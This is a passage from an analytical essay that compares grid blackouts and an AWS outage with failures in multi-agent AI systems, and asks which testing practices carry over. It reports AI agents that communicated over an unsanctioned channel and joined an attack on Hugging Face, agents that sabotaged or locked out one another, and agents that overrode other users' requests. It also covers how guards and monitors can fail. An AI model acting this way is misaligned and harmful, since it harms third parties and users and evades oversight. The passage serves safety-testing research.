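Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but other systems did not recover with them. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one and has to renew it regularly. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. There were so many to renew that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which had renewed all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

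New servers then came into service before their network settings had reached them. Automatic health checks alternately failed and passed some of these servers, so the system kept removing and restoring capacity. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered another automatic response that removed more capacity. Connection errors stopped after engineers disabled this response at 9:36 a.m. Like the relays in several blackouts, the health checks had disconnected working equipment.

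A search over failed components would probably have missed the trigger, which required an Enactor to be slow at a particular moment. If one Enactor stops, two others remain, and if all three stop, the last plan should stay in place. A search could treat delays as faults, but it would then also have to vary their length and timing.

The later stages would have been easier to test, because a tester could have let many leases expire and watched the recovery without having to predict what might cause them to expire in practice. AWS has announced a test suite for this recovery process and a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

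### The four questions for a group of agents

The starting state of an agent ecosystem includes the model version, the instructions, the contents of each agent's memory, its permissions and the channels through which it can reach other agents. Testers can be wrong about these channels even in a controlled test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another were communicating on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and that 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A model that treated the agents as isolated would have had the same kind of error as a grid model with a missing line.

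A search over combinations of faulty agents may miss triggers that involve no faulty agent. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three agents were each told to move the same program to a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. With every model tested, the agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Each agent had a legitimate task, so a search over faulty agents could not have included this trigger, just as a search over outages could not have included the deliberate disconnection that preceded the 2006 split of the European grid.

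Conflicts of this kind can arise without contradictory orders. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested everyday situations in which several people share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The problems included stalling as teams grew and agents overriding other users' requests. A search would therefore have to vary the combinations of goals as well as the faults.

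A test can miss the mechanism that spreads a failure if testers replace that part of the system with a stand-in. A test using a simulated database with unlimited capacity can show how a false note spreads, but it cannot show an overloaded queue. Testers need realistic limits, time-outs and retries, which drove much of the Amazon failure. They also need a memory that persists between tasks, or an error stored there will disappear when the test ends.

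The last question is whether anyone could act on a warning. Xie and colleagues built a guard that splits each message into single claims, checks them and blocks or returns those it finds false. Averaged over their tests, the guard kept 89 to 94 percent of runs free of the planted error, depending on its settings. With the checks running but the blocking switched off, only 3.1 percent of runs ended without the error, hardly more than the 2.2 percent without any guard. In 2012, India's control centres could likewise warn the states but could not make them reduce their imports.

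Blocking also has drawbacks. Two other guards in the same tests kept the error out of 76 to 79 percent of runs, but only 11 to 16 percent of runs produced a usable result without the error. The guards contained the failure largely by stopping the work, much as a grid operator contains an overload by disconnecting customers. Paliskara and colleagues found a less disruptive measure for group food orders. Preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did.

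In both power grids and networks of AI agents, a warning can come too late to be useful. Errors become harder to correct as agents build on them. In one workflow studied by Xie and colleagues, agents did an average of one round of contaminated work before a correction at the second step, and 3.9 rounds before a correction at the sixth. In Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents, a classifier checked every command before it ran, so this protection did not depend on a person noticing in time. A separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions offline.

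### Where agents differ from grids

When a power line fails, the remaining lines share its load, but an agent that sends a false statement to ten others gives each of them the whole statement. A single agent can also stop the error by checking and rejecting it, whereas a grid operator can remove excess load only by changing generation or cutting off customers. At least for errors in content, agent networks have no equivalent of the equations that let grid planners rule out millions of pairs of outages without simulating them. Grid screening methods may work better for overloads of shared computers and queues, which do have capacity limits.

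Agents also change faster than transmission lines, because a software update may alter an agent's behavior but leaves a line's impedance the same. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with conflicting instructions, 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. More capable models did not always behave better, since Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before reaching a truce. The same model may also respond differently to the same fault if its memory or instructions are different. A list of dangerous combinations could therefore go out of date with the next update, even if the team's structure stayed the same.

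The main advantage of testing agents rather than grids is that testers can run the actual agents. Grid planners have to represent a generator by equations, which may not match the real machine. A developer can copy an agent with its model, instructions and memory, then run a thousand copies, each with a different fault. This removes much of the doubt about whether a simulation includes the right mechanism.

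Some of the doubt remains, because a test still has to use stand-ins for the people, live services and other companies' agents outside it. Testing real agents also risks harm outside the test, which simulating a grid does not. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation.

### Which practices carry over

The blackout record supports several practices for testing agents, but researchers have tried only some of them on agents. In the table, "analogy" means that the argument for a practice relies on evidence from grids or ordinary automation.

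| Practice | Support from blackouts | Evidence from agents or other automation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a shared cause as one trigger | Trees under three lines, 2003 | The same error given to one agent or to all | Tested on small teams |
| Include faults in guards and monitors | Relays in 2003 and 2012, stalled alarms in 2003 | One guard tested with parts switched off; Amazon's health checks | Partly tested |
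| Start from logged real states | Wrong or outdated models in 2003 and 2025 | A method for replaying agents' message logs | Analogy |
| Simulate planned changes first | Disconnection of a German line, 2006 | Different model versions behave differently | Analogy |
| Limit what automatic protection can remove at once | Plants tripping on high voltage, 2025 | Amazon's planned limit on removing capacity | Analogy |

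Searching over shared causes would make the team of 1,000 much easier to test. Its agents had at least six things in common: the model, the initial instructions, the gateway, the database, the code repository and the classifier that checked commands. If each had ten failure modes, there would be 60 single faults and 1,500 pairs of faults in different components. At one minute per test, testing all of these would take about 26 hours, compared with 95 years for every pair of agents. Even if each test took the full 28.7 hours, the 60 single faults would need only 72 days on one copy of the system. As with the trees in Ohio, the search would miss any cause that nobody had thought to list.

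Guards and monitors belong on that list because they can share the agents' flaws. Anderson recommends that a monitor always run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. This is sensible, but the correlated forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini suggest that models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Testers could check for shared mistakes by giving the monitor the same misleading input as the agents and counting how often both accept it. They should also test what happens when a monitor fails silently, since FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms in 2003 as a sign that all was well.

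Logs can supply realistic starting states, including the unfinished tasks and old notes that a fresh test environment lacks. Xie and colleagues describe how their guard can process a team's message logs, even if the team never used the guard, and trace which agent introduced a false claim, but they evaluated only the live version. Replaying a log shows only what happened. To find out what another fault would have done, a tester has to restart the agents from the logged state and let them continue, because every later message might change. That requires a record of each agent's memory, permissions and model version at that moment, as well as its messages.
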